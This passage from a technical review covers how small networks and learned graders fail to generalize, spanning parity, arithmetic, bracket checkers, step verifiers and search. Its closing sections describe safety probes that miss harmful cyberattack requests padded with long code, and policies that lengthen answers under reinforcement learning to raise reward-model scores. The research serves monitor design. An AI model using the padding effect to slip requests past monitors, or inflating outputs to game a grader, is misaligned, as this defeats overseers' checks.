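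Perhaps the clearest evidence comes from the training sets that start with the shortest strings and move to the next length only when the shorter ones run out. A six-layer transformer with a chain of thought needed 824 training strings to learn parity up to length 10. There are 1,020 strings of two to nine bits, and up to a fifth of them were set aside for validation, so the 10-bit strings begin at about that point. To learn parity up to length 20, the transformer needed about a million strings, which is roughly the number of strings of 2 to 19 bits. So it seems to have learned the longest strings only once it had seen some. An LSTM that output the parity as it read needed just seven strings in both cases, none longer than three bits.

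Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers tend to learn a separate solution for each length. This is plausible, but the amount of data a network needs is only indirect evidence about what it computes. With a chain of thought, part of the difficulty may be finding the inputs. If every string has 30 bits, the tenth bit is always the same distance before the tenth running total. If lengths vary, so does this distance, and the network must learn to locate the right bit before it can apply a rule to it.

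When the network outputs totals as it reads, the distance is always zero, but the comparison has a different problem because the training set of 20-number sums never covered just one length. A transformer that reads from left to right also learns every shorter sum along the way. The mixture may need more examples partly because only about one in 19 of its examples has the full length. That could account for a factor of about 19, but the measured factor was over 200.

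At twice the maximum training length, transformers performed at or close to chance in every setting. Recurrent networks were mostly perfect when they output totals as they read, but close to chance when they had to write the totals afterwards. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks struggle to recall the inputs in the second case because they have to keep the whole string in a fixed-size memory. Across architectures and kinds of supervision, κ was high when models succeeded at the greater length and low when they failed.

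Transformers did worst when they were trained with only the final answer as the target, as a developer would usually train a string classifier. They learned parity at length 10 but not at length 20, even with the largest training set available. An LSTM learned it for all lengths up to 20 from 64 examples.

### Early work on arithmetic

The first studies of length generalization in language models found similar limits on parity and arithmetic. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained models on short problems, including parity, and found that the models did poorly on longer ones regardless of model size.

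Addition was easier. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on five-digit sums and got correct answers on 15-digit ones by encoding the distances between digits rather than their absolute positions. The same method failed for multiplication, but adding a few dozen long examples to the training set largely fixed this.

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization but Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) later extended addition from 40 digits to 100. Success depended heavily on the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training data, so networks with the same design and training examples could perform very differently on long sums. A trained network's high score at a greater length is therefore evidence about that particular network rather than the training method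 in general.

### Two-digit sums in a three-digit layout

A network may get longer sums wrong because of the representation (how the numbers are laid out as symbols), because of the position encoding, or because the rule it has learned is wrong. One accuracy figure for longer numbers can't separate these causes. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, tried to separate them in tiny transformers with one or two layers. ("OOD" means "out of distribution".)

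The basic training set contained all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056. Adding one column combines two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1, which gives 200 possible cases, and the training set covered all of them. A missing case of column addition therefore could not explain a failure on three-digit numbers.

Shintani first wrote the same sums with an extra zero in each number, as in 049+007=0056. Exact accuracy fell from 92.0% to 0.08%. Other position-encoding schemes, including ones designed to help the network match digits of the same place value, left accuracy below 0.1%. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the padded sums to 44.3% but lowered it on the original layout to 58.9%. The test shows that a network can fail even when the numbers and the rule stay the same. It doesn't fully separate the effect of representation from that of position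 encoding, because the extra zeros also move most of the digits to new positions.

Networks trained on both layouts still got almost no genuine three-digit sums right, probably because the training data allowed a statistical shortcut. When two numbers below 100 are added, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 otherwise. A network can therefore learn to write the carry in the hundreds place without learning to add a hundreds column. This works for every training sum but fails on most three-digit ones.

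To test this explanation, Shintani compared the network's scores for the true hundreds digit and for the digit that the carry alone would produce. The network scored the carry digit much higher. Adding training examples aimed at the hundreds digit reversed this ranking, but adding the same number of duplicates of old examples did not. This second comparison isolates the learned rule best, because the position scheme and the amount of training are the same and only the content of the added examples differs.

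Accuracy barely improved, however, because correcting the hundreds digit exposed errors in the lower digits. On sums with no carry into the hundreds column, the network now got the top two digits right 69% of the time, but it also got the lower two right in only 5% of those cases. Teaching the lower digits together with the correct upper ones produced the next improvement. The table gives exact accuracy on three-digit sums for one-layer networks, averaged over five seeds.

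| Training | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layouts | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Both layouts, plus duplicated examples | 0% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| Both layouts, plus examples aimed at the hundreds digit | 3.3% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| After carry repair, plus a control set | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| After carry repair, plus examples of the lower digits | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
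| After carry repair, plus lower digits taught with the correct upper ones | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |

Two-layer networks reached 72% to 75% with the same kind of examples. Nearly all of their remaining wrong answers with correct upper digits were wrong only in the tens digit. In a separate study with ten seeds, examples aimed at the tens digit raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.2% on sums that carry into the thousands.

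Each repair depended on someone working out what was wrong and supplying suitable examples. The networks were also very small and made mistakes on 8% of the sums in their training set, so limited capacity may explain some of the errors. The order of the stages could well differ in a larger model.

### Multiplication on a grid

Another approach gives the network an ideal representation to see whether the failure disappears. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) does this for binary multiplication. The input is a grid containing the product of every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Long multiplication then consists of moving values diagonally to the first column and passing carries along that column. At each step, each cell's new value depends only on the cell and its immediate neighbours. Networks learned this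 single step from grids for numbers of 2 to 6 bits. At test time, they applied it repeatedly until the grid stopped changing.

A neural cellular automaton with 321 parameters computed every test product correctly at lengths up to 4,096 bits. It uses the same small network to update every cell from its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The test used 50 random pairs at each length above 16 bits. Five other networks received the same grids: a transformer without position encodings, two with different encodings, a state-space model called Mamba, and a network that processes each cell separately. The accuracy of all five fell to 0% beyond the training lengths.

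If the grid removes the representation problem, the transformers must have failed for another reason. Wei reports that every network predicted single steps perfectly in training and argues that the transformers could not repeat the step reliably on larger grids. Attention spreads over more cells as the grid grows, so the same weights no longer carry out the same step, which would make the learned rule depend on the size of the input.

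The comparison is weaker than it looks. The network that processes each cell separately can't have learned the step perfectly, because a cell's next value depends on a neighbour that the network never sees. It is also unclear how a transformer without position encodings could tell which cells are neighbours. The two transformers with encodings are a fairer test, but a larger grid gives them new positions as well as more cells, so the experiment can't separate the effect of position encoding from that of attention. The automaton's architecture forces it to use one local rule everywhere. Its success shows that short examples contain enough information to learn the step, but isn't evidence about whether a transformer would extract that information.

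An earlier paper, *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026), trained similar automata on 16-bit inputs and reported perfect parity and addition up to a million bits. It did not run transformers on these tasks. Its most useful result for choosing test inputs is that the addition automaton needed 22 steps to add two random million-bit numbers, but 1,000,001 steps to add 1 to a string of a million ones. The second sum takes longer because one carry has to cross the whole number, whereas carries in random sums seldom travel far.

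Long carries are rare in random sums, so a network that could pass a carry at most 30 places would be right on more than 99.9% of random million-bit sums. It would appear to generalize almost perfectly to any practical length, yet it would fail to add 1 to a string of 40 ones. Testing on longer random strings can therefore miss a faulty rule for addition, although it exposes one for parity because the longer strings contain new totals. A test of length generalization needs inputs in which distant symbols affect the answer.

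### Heuristics inside language models

The networks in most of these experiments are far smaller than the language models behind graders. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how pretrained language models with billions of parameters answer short arithmetic questions without writing out steps. By intervening on internal activations, they found the parts of each model that most affected its answers. A small set of neurons accounted for much of the models' arithmetic. Each neuron responded to a simple numerical pattern, such as an operand falling within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fitted the pattern. No single neuron determined the result, but together they usually favoured the right answer.

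Like the parity networks, the models had found a way to get the right answer without carrying out the procedure that people learn at school. The study did not test length generalization, but rules tied to particular ranges of numbers have no obvious extension beyond them. The study also doesn't show that language models can't add long numbers, since a model can write out the steps or run a program. The result is most relevant to a grader that has to judge a calculation in a single pass and so can do neither.

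## Experiments on small networks trained to check

Small networks trained to output a verdict provide the most direct controlled evidence about learned checkers, because researchers can count wrong verdicts exactly and choose inputs on which different learned rules would give different verdicts. The tasks range from accepting or rejecting a string to deciding partway through a search whether to continue or backtrack.

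### Verdicts on strings of up to 500 symbols

Early work on recognizing languages often did not train networks to classify strings as valid or invalid. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, trained transformers on 27 languages, in most cases on strings of up to 50 symbols. The networks saw only valid strings and had to predict, at each position, which symbols could legally come next.

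Transformers' success on longer strings depended heavily on their position encodings. In one language, each string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's and then an equally long run of c's. On strings of 101 to 150 symbols from this language, transformers without position encodings scored 100%, while those with absolute encodings scored 5.3%. Transformers did worse than LSTMs on languages with periodic patterns or modular counting. A network could act as a checker by rejecting a string at the first symbol it had not predicted, but its prediction accuracy doesn't measure how often it would wrongly accept or reject strings.

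In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained networks directly to decide whether a string belongs to a given language. They tested 18 languages on a transformer, an LSTM and a simpler recurrent network, each with five layers and about 64,000 parameters. Each training set contained 10,000 strings of at most 40 symbols, about half of them in the language. Test strings had up to 500 symbols, so more than 90% were longer than any training string.

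The table gives accuracy on the test strings for nine of the languages. Each average covers ten runs with the training objective that scored best. In these runs, Butoi and colleagues used strings of up to 40 symbols to decide when to stop training. The best scores come from 40 runs in which they used strings of up to 80 symbols instead, which gave the networks some guidance about greater lengths.

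| The checker should accept | Transformer, average | Transformer, best | LSTM, average | LSTM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings that start with 1 | 98% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Strings with an even number of switches between 0 and 1 | 99% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Strings with more ones than zeros | 97% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Moves on a ring of five positions, then the correct final position | 84% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
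| Repetitions of 01 | 72% | 86% | 97% | 100% |
| Two kinds of bracket, nested at most three deep | 70% | 82% | 91% | 98% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 with the correct result | 69% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| Binary additions with the correct sum | 64% | 88% | 74% | 92% |
| Strings with an odd number of ones | 56% | 60% | 90% | 100% |

Butoi and colleagues report that error, measured by cross-entropy, usually stayed stable as strings got longer. Cross-entropy penalizes a wrong verdict more heavily the more confident it is. In earlier experiments by Delétang and colleagues, networks had to produce an answer rather than check one, and their accuracy often fell sharply with length.

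Stable error is reassuring only when it is low, and the transformers' error was often high. They did well on the three languages at the top of the table, where a single symbol usually has little effect on the verdict, or only one or two positions matter. They did badly on parity, as expected from Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity argument. They also did badly on the bracket language, even though researchers have shown how to construct a transformer that recognizes it.

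These averages don't show where a checker starts to fail. On parity, a network that was right on every string of up to 40 bits and guessed on all longer ones would score about 54%. The average transformer scored 56%, so it may have learned parity at the training lengths and failed on slightly longer strings, or it may never have learned parity properly.

### Why a verdict can be easier than an answer

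To reverse a string of 200 symbols, a network must put every symbol in the right position, including positions it never had to fill during training. It can make a mistake at any of them. To check a claimed reversal, it can compare each symbol with its counterpart in parallel and then output one bit. Random guessing almost never produces a correct reversal, but it gives the correct verdict on a claimed one half the time.

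Some languages also have a much simpler test than their definition suggests. For example, a binary string has an even number of switches between 0 and 1 exactly when its first and last symbols are the same. To check whether the number is even, the network only has to compare those two symbols, whatever the string's length, and doesn't need to track a state along the whole string.

On the language of even switches, Delétang and colleagues' transformers struggled and their recurrent networks excelled, while Butoi and colleagues found the opposite. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a verdict, because the training set-ups also differed.

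Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. In the ring task, the input lists moves (left, right or stay) and ends with a claimed final position. Recurrent networks had solved a related task perfectly when they only had to output the position. None of the three architectures scored above 93% as checkers, which must also confirm that the string has the right format.

### The choice of invalid strings

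A checker's accuracy depends on which invalid strings it has to reject. Butoi and colleagues generated these strings by drawing a random string half the time and making a few random edits to a valid string the other half. Each edit inserted, deleted or replaced one symbol. In both cases, a program discarded any string that was valid.

For most languages, random strings are easy to reject. Only about one in 18 billion random 40-symbol strings belongs to the bracket language in the table, and nearly all the others break its rules in many places, so a checker can reject them by any crude sign of disorder. In parity, however, every invalid string is one edit away from a valid one, because flipping any single bit changes whether the string is valid.

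Butoi and colleagues compared a transformer's error on invalid strings with the number of edits needed to make each string valid. For both the bracket language and repetitions of 01, error was highest on strings only one or two edits from being valid, although the training set contained many such strings.

On the ring task, all three architectures struggled with strings that had the right format but the wrong final position. Their best score of 93% could come from a checker that confirms the format but never works out where the moves lead. Such a checker would never reject a correct string, but it would accept every well-formed string with a wrong answer. Larger networks, more training data and more near misses did not fix the problem.

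Results on binary addition were similar. The recurrent networks erred only by accepting well-formed sums with wrong answers. The transformer also rejected some correct sums and accepted some strings with extra plus or equals signs.

Butoi and colleagues added language modelling and the prediction of legal next symbols to the training objective, so that the checker also had to make predictions at each symbol. Each addition helped in some cases and hurt in others, and training on the verdict alone most often gave the best results.

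### Brackets that fit two rules

A training set can also leave out the very strings that would separate the intended rule from a simpler one. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 round brackets. Every string in the training set was consistent with two rules:

- **Equal counts:** accept if the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
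- **Correct nesting:** accept if the counts are equal and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

Half the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. After training, every network was at least 99% accurate on new strings of the same kinds. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts but wrong nesting. These strings were no longer than the training strings, so the test measures how the networks handle a change in structure, not length generalization.

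The string `())(()` has three opening and three closing brackets, so the equal-counts rule accepts it. From left to right, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones after each symbol is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened, so the nesting rule rejects the string.

| Verdicts on the 1,000 strings | Networks |
|---|---|
| Accepts all of them, as equal counts requires | 66 |
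| Accepts those that start with an opening bracket | 18 |
| Rejects at least 90% | 28 |
| Anything else | 158 |

Only three of the 28 networks in the third row rejected every string. If the intended rule was correct nesting, the 66 networks in the first row had a false acceptance rate of 100% on these strings, despite nearly perfect scores on ordinary test strings. Li and colleagues say the networks cluster around a few rules. This describes the shallowest networks well, but the three-layer networks varied widely.

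The 18 networks that relied on the first symbol are perhaps the most worrying, because they apparently applied one rule to ordinary strings and another to the new kind. They couldn't have used the first-symbol rule on ordinary strings, where it accepts half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it on ordinary strings but not on the new kind. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the fact that all 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to remove unused parts of a network.

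No one-layer network learned correct nesting, which makes sense because a network has to compute the running difference at each position before it can look for a negative value. Two-layer networks were the most likely to learn nesting. But even among networks with the same architecture and settings, the share of strings rejected could differ by more than 90 percentage points depending on the random seed or the order of training examples.

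Testing on longer strings would not reliably reveal that a checker uses the equal-counts rule. The rule only compares two totals, and transformers tend to carry that comparison over to greater lengths. On completely random strings, the rule's errors become rarer with length. About 12% of random 40-symbol strings have equal counts but wrong nesting, compared with about 4% of random 400-symbol strings, so the checker's accuracy would rise from about 88% to 96%.

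### Predicting which rule a network has learned

Li and colleagues also asked whether a network's activations on ordinary strings could be used to predict how it would classify the unfamiliar ones. They looked at the attention heads that feed into the verdict at the end of the string. In some networks, a head consistently distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. A network that had learned only to compare the total numbers of opening and closing brackets would not obviously need this distinction.

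Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the unfamiliar strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had one, so the head is more useful for confirming that a network has learned nesting than for ruling it out.

Li and colleagues then tried to predict the behaviour of networks they had set aside. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

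| Information used | Held-out networks, familiar settings | Held-out networks, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the settings were familiar, they predicted the network's rule better than signs inside the network did. For new combinations of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless for prediction, but the internal signs still helped.

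These heads do not always cause the behaviour that they predict. Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns by making every head attend evenly to all earlier symbols. Networks with heads that always focused on violations of nesting then falsely accepted more of the unfamiliar strings. Networks with heads that focused on violations only when the whole string had too many closing brackets falsely accepted fewer, even though both kinds of head were associated with correct nesting. The intervention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so a test on ordinary strings would have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

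The method worked here because Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules and could compare hundreds of networks. The developer of a grader usually has one network and no list of the rules it might have learned.

### Changing the rule by changing the training strings

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to control which bracket rule a network learns by using only strings on which the two rules agree. They started from 30 of Li and colleagues' networks and drew on a theory of Bayesian learning. When two solutions fit the training data equally well, the theory favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient, λ. This number roughly measures how precisely training has to set the weights to keep the error low. With n training examples, the odds in favour of nesting over equal counts are approximately

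n^(λ_equal − λ_nested).

If n is 200,000 and the difference in λ is 1, the odds are about 200,000 to 1. So even a small change to the training set could have a large effect if it changed the two coefficients by different amounts. However, ordinary training is not Bayesian, and Wang and Murfet treat the correspondence as a hypothesis.

They estimated how each training string affected λ for networks that followed each rule. Two kinds of string stood out, and both rules reject both kinds:

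- **Almost nested:** a correctly nested string with two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())))`.
- **Almost equal:** a string whose counts differ by two and in which closing brackets outnumber opening ones for much of its length.

Wang and Murfet replaced some of the ordinary invalid strings with extra copies of either the almost-equal strings or the almost-nested strings, and trained 100 networks on each training set. Networks trained with the original strings rejected an average of 31.0% of the test strings with equal counts and wrong nesting. The average rose to 49.7% with the extra almost-equal strings and fell to 0.4% with the extra almost-nested strings. All 100 networks in the almost-nested group learned the equal-count rule.

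Counting brackets is enough to reject all of the almost-nested strings, so they don't eliminate the equal-counts rule. A developer might well have added them in the hope of teaching nesting, since they are near misses of the nesting rule, but near misses exclude a simpler rule only if it misclassifies them.

The theory explained only part of the result. As predicted, the almost-nested strings raised λ for the nesting solutions and left it nearly unchanged for equal counts. Wang and Murfet had expected the almost-equal strings to raise λ for equal counts, but λ fell for both solutions. It fell further for nesting, so the shift went in the intended direction for a different reason.

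### Checking each step of a calculation

When a checker judges each step of a solution separately, its errors affect all later steps. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied this in transformers with 1, 4 or 16 million parameters that multiply whole numbers or solve Sudoku puzzles. The same network proposes each step and marks it correct or incorrect. If it rejects a step, it tries again from the same point.

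To compute 34 × 25, the network starts from 34 × 25 + 0. It removes the 5 and adds 34 × 5 to the running total, which gives 34 × 20 + 170. Removing the 20 then gives 34 × 0 + 850, so the answer is 850. Every expression has the same value if the steps are right. If the network had written 34 × 20 + 160, it should have rejected the step.

The checker's input is only the current line and the proposed step, so it doesn't grow with the number of steps taken. Larger numbers still make checking harder, because each step involves a longer multiplication and addition. In Sudoku, the board stays the same size throughout.

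Yu and colleagues worked out when checking of this kind improves the final answer. Suppose that a proposed step is right with probability p, and that the checker has a false acceptance rate a and a false rejection rate b. In their simplified model, the network can retry as often as it likes, but it can't recover once it has accepted a wrong step. The probability that an accepted step is right is then

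p′ = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a),

and a solution of n steps is right with probability (p′)ⁿ. Without checking, the probability would be pⁿ. Checking improves the result exactly when a + b is less than 1. Random guessing gives a + b = 1, so any checker that does better than guessing helps.

If 90% of proposed steps are right and the problem takes 20 steps, the network succeeds 12% of the time without checking. A poor checker that rejects 30% of right steps and passes 30% of wrong ones raises this to 39%. A checker that rejects 60% of right steps and passes 50% of wrong ones lowers it to 7%.

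A checker can therefore switch from helping to harming as problems get larger. If both error rates were 30% on short numbers but 55% on long ones, the same procedure would improve answers to short problems and worsen answers to long ones. A developer who measured the benefit only on short problems would not see the harm.

The assumption of unlimited retries ignores the extra attempts that false rejections cause. A checker with a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 90% meets the condition, but the network in the same example would need more than ten attempts per step on average. Yu and colleagues found in experiments that checking improved accuracy as long as the network did not reject too many correct steps.

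Some wrong steps become apparent only later, as when a guess in Sudoku leads to a dead end. Yu and colleagues therefore also let the network go back to an earlier step after a fixed number of rejections. According to their theorem, going back helps on long enough problems if the checker rejects steps more often after an undetected error than on a sound path, and if the network has enough attempts at each step. On short problems, going back may only waste effort or abandon a sound path.

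Yu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding the networks only for correct final answers. Accuracy improved on problems like those in training, and the networks often checked and retried more. But the researchers conclude that the networks mainly learned to exploit shallow statistical patterns, and that the training did little to reduce the checker's errors.

The formula shows how answers can improve without better checking. In the 20-step example with both error rates at 30%, raising the share of right proposals from 90% to 95% increases the success rate from 39% to 64% with the same checker. So more frequent checking and better final answers after reinforcement learning are not evidence of a better checker. Developers have to measure the checker's two error rates directly to find out whether it has improved.

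### Checking the state of a search

When a checker reads the whole record of a task, earlier steps can also affect its verdict when they should not. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, using transformers that, at each step of a search, either extend the current partial solution or backtrack to try another option.

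The main task was 3-SAT, which involves assigning true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list is satisfied. In one small example, setting v₁ to true forces v₂ to be false, because one condition rules out both being true. Setting v₃ to true then violates another condition, so the correct verdict is to backtrack. Setting v₃ to false instead satisfies every condition.

A separate program worked out the consequences of each choice and wrote any contradiction into the record, so the transformer only had to detect the contradiction and backtrack. The verdict should therefore depend only on the current state. This resembles checking parity when the input gives the running parity beside each bit, because the information needed for the verdict is nearby in the input.

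#### Items spread across a long record

Phua and colleagues first studied what happens when the relevant facts are spread through the record. In a simpler task, a network explores a tree and may leave a branching point only after visiting all k of its branches. The record lists visits in the order they happened, so the network has to find k separate entries to decide whether it may leave. They call the resulting failure "scattered retrieval".

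If the network finds each entry with probability r, it finds all k of them with probability rᵏ. Phua and colleagues estimated r from trees with 4 branches, and the formula matched the decline in accuracy on larger trees, with some deviation at 128 branches.

This is the independent-error baseline again, so the decline can occur without a wrong rule. It depends on the number of facts needed to reach the verdict, which may differ from the length of the record. The remedy is to change the record, for example by listing the branches already visited at each step. With that change, the network learned the task about as well as one that needed no such list.

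#### Different verdicts for the same state

Transformers trained on whole search records did not rely only on the current state, even when each step contained that state in full. Phua and colleagues call this history entanglement. In recorded searches, earlier events are correlated with the right next action, so training rewards a network for using the history as well as the current state.

Phua and colleagues tested whether a network's choices depend on how a search reached its current state. They used 28,420 pairs of 3-SAT searches that had reached the same state by different routes, with identical text describing that state. An ordinary transformer preferred the same next action in only 71.4% of the pairs. On a graph-colouring task, the figure was 89.1% of 458 pairs. These actions include the choice of what to try next as well as the verdict, so not every disagreement is a checking error.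 But in a separate test of the verdict alone, the network also became less able to recognize contradictions when they removed the history.

The comparison is valuable because it holds fixed everything that should affect the verdict, which a plot of accuracy against length can't do.

#### Blocking access to earlier steps

Phua and colleagues' remedy, Selective State Attention, lets the network attend only to the problem statement and the current step, not to earlier steps. If position numbers also restart at each step, two identical states must produce identical outputs. The masked network gave the same output for both states in 100% of the pairs.

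That figure confirms the design but doesn't show that the verdicts are right. The search's success rate is more informative. Phua and colleagues measured it on 50-variable problems, both with the full history as input and with only the problem and the current state.

| Network | Training data | Solved with history | Solved without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 5,000 full records | 16.5% | 4.8% |
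| Masked transformer | 5,000 full records | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary transformer | 5,000 single states | not tested | 69.3% |
| Ordinary transformer | 100,000 single states | not tested | 93.0% |
| Small network reading features of the state | 100,000 single states | not tested | 99.2% |

An ordinary transformer could therefore learn a good state-based procedure if its training examples contained only single states. The 5,000 full records contained about 150,000 decisions, so a lack of examples doesn't explain its failure on them. The masked network still did badly when the full history was present. Phua and colleagues attribute this to position numbers beyond the range seen in training, since the mask blocks any influence from the content of earlier steps.

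These success rates depend on both the verdicts and the choice of what to try next. When Phua and colleagues supplied perfect verdicts, the masked network solved every problem, but the ordinary one still fell well short. Its reliance on history had affected its choices as well as its verdicts.

Less drastic remedies failed. Randomly removing earlier steps during training left the success rate without history at 3.8%, and showing the network only the three most recent steps left it at 3.2%. An LSTM solved 3.1% of the problems, so recurrent networks' advantage on strings did not carry over to this task. Another ordinary transformer, which received extra information about the state, scored 99.1% on recorded searches but solved at most 2% of problems when it ran the search itself.

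Phua and colleagues also tried rewarding the network for giving the same output for the same state. The network became more consistent by continuing at every contradiction, a false acceptance rate of 100%. Consistency tests therefore have to be paired with accuracy tests.

A false rejection in this kind of search causes backtracking from a sound state, which can discard the only route to a solution. The masked network made few enough false rejections for the search to work, though it still missed some contradictions.

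The same pattern appeared in graph colouring, a block-stacking task and the parsing of ambiguous expressions. Phua and colleagues suggest that language models searching over their own reasoning may have the same problem, and that clearing earlier steps from the input might help without retraining. They did not test this on large models. Clearing earlier steps could work only if the current step contained all the information needed for the verdict. In their experiments, a program guaranteed that it did.

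The result also covers only contradictions the program had already exposed. A state can be unsolvable before it visibly violates any condition, and a checker must look ahead to recognize this. Phua and colleagues added a learned checker for such states, but it brought no benefit.

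## Graders trained on short or easy work and tested on other work

When researchers know what a grader was trained on, they can say whether its test inputs differ from the training data in length, difficulty or how the solutions are built. For large models, such tests come closest to the experiments with bits and brackets, but the effects of length and difficulty are harder to separate because longer solutions in natural text usually belong to harder problems.

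### How training against a grader lengthens its inputs

Graders partly cause the work they judge to grow longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on pairs of answers with one marked as better. They then used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter language models to score well with these graders. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions, and from 59 to 94 in conversation.

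Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training to find out how much of the higher reward came from length. In this comparison, 2% of the improvement remained on general questions, 53% on technical questions and 27% in conversation. The 2% figure is shaky because few answers had similar lengths before and after training. In a second run that kept the model closer to its starting point, 15% remained.

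Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On general questions, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time. Training with the real reward model raised this only to 58%. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may also have favoured longer answers.

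The preference for length was hard to remove. When the researchers balanced the training pairs so that the better answer was not usually the longer one, the scores from the reward model for general questions stopped correlating with length. But the model's accuracy at picking the better answer fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly above chance.

This kind of training also makes answers less like those the grader learned from. Answers in the conversation data averaged 45 tokens, and the trained model's answers were about twice as long. That is a small shift by current standards. An agent's record is far longer, since it includes the files and program output the agent read as well as what it wrote.

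### Probes trained on short prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger shift. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The attacks in the training data were shorter than 10,000 tokens. They made the long test prompts by surrounding short requests with entire code repositories, which brought the prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens.

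The table gives results for seven probe designs. A missed attack is a false acceptance, and a false alarm on an ordinary prompt is a false rejection.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
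| Highest value of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Highest single token, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores over the prompt. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. With 100 ordinary tokens around the attack, the average is 2 and the probe raises an alarm. With 899,900 ordinary tokens, the average is about −0.999 and the probe misses the attack. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because the attack raises the average by only about 0.0007, and the average for ordinary code probably varies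 by more than that.

An attention-weighted average gives more weight to tokens that look important, but the weights must add up to one. If one token's attention score is 10 points above all the others, it receives e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + n) of the weight, where n is the number of other tokens. That is 96% among 1,000 other tokens and 2.4% among 900,000. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the probe that uses this average raises no alarms on ordinary long prompts and misses most of the attacks, although they at one point describe it as raising too many alarms on long inputs.

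The averaging probes had learned a statistical shortcut. In a short attack prompt, the harmful request makes up much of the text, so a probe can do well by measuring how harmful the text is on average. The intended rule is to flag a prompt if any part of it is harmful. The two rules give different results when a short harmful request sits in a large amount of harmless code. Length matters only because it lowers the harmful share of the text, so a prompt of a million harmful tokens would still trigger the probe.

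A language model could handle the same prompts if it was capable enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to give a verdict, missed 6.1% of the long attacks and 8.6% of the short ones, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55.4% of the long attacks.

### Replacing the average with a maximum

Kramár and colleagues redesigned the probes so that adding harmless text to an attack prompt can't lower its score. In one design, MultiMax, several heads each score every token, and the probe adds up each head's highest score. Another design computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result.

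The more windows an ordinary prompt has, the more likely it is that one will score above the threshold by accident. Suppose each window has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, independently of the others. A prompt with 1,000 windows then causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one with 900,000 windows does so 59% of the time. Some of the redesigned probes had this problem. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but also raised an alarm on 82% of ordinary long prompts.

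Choosing between averaging a process reward model's step scores and taking the lowest involves the same trade-off. The probe with 10-token windows seems to avoid the worst problems of both methods, perhaps because a single odd token affects a window less than it affects a maximum over tokens.

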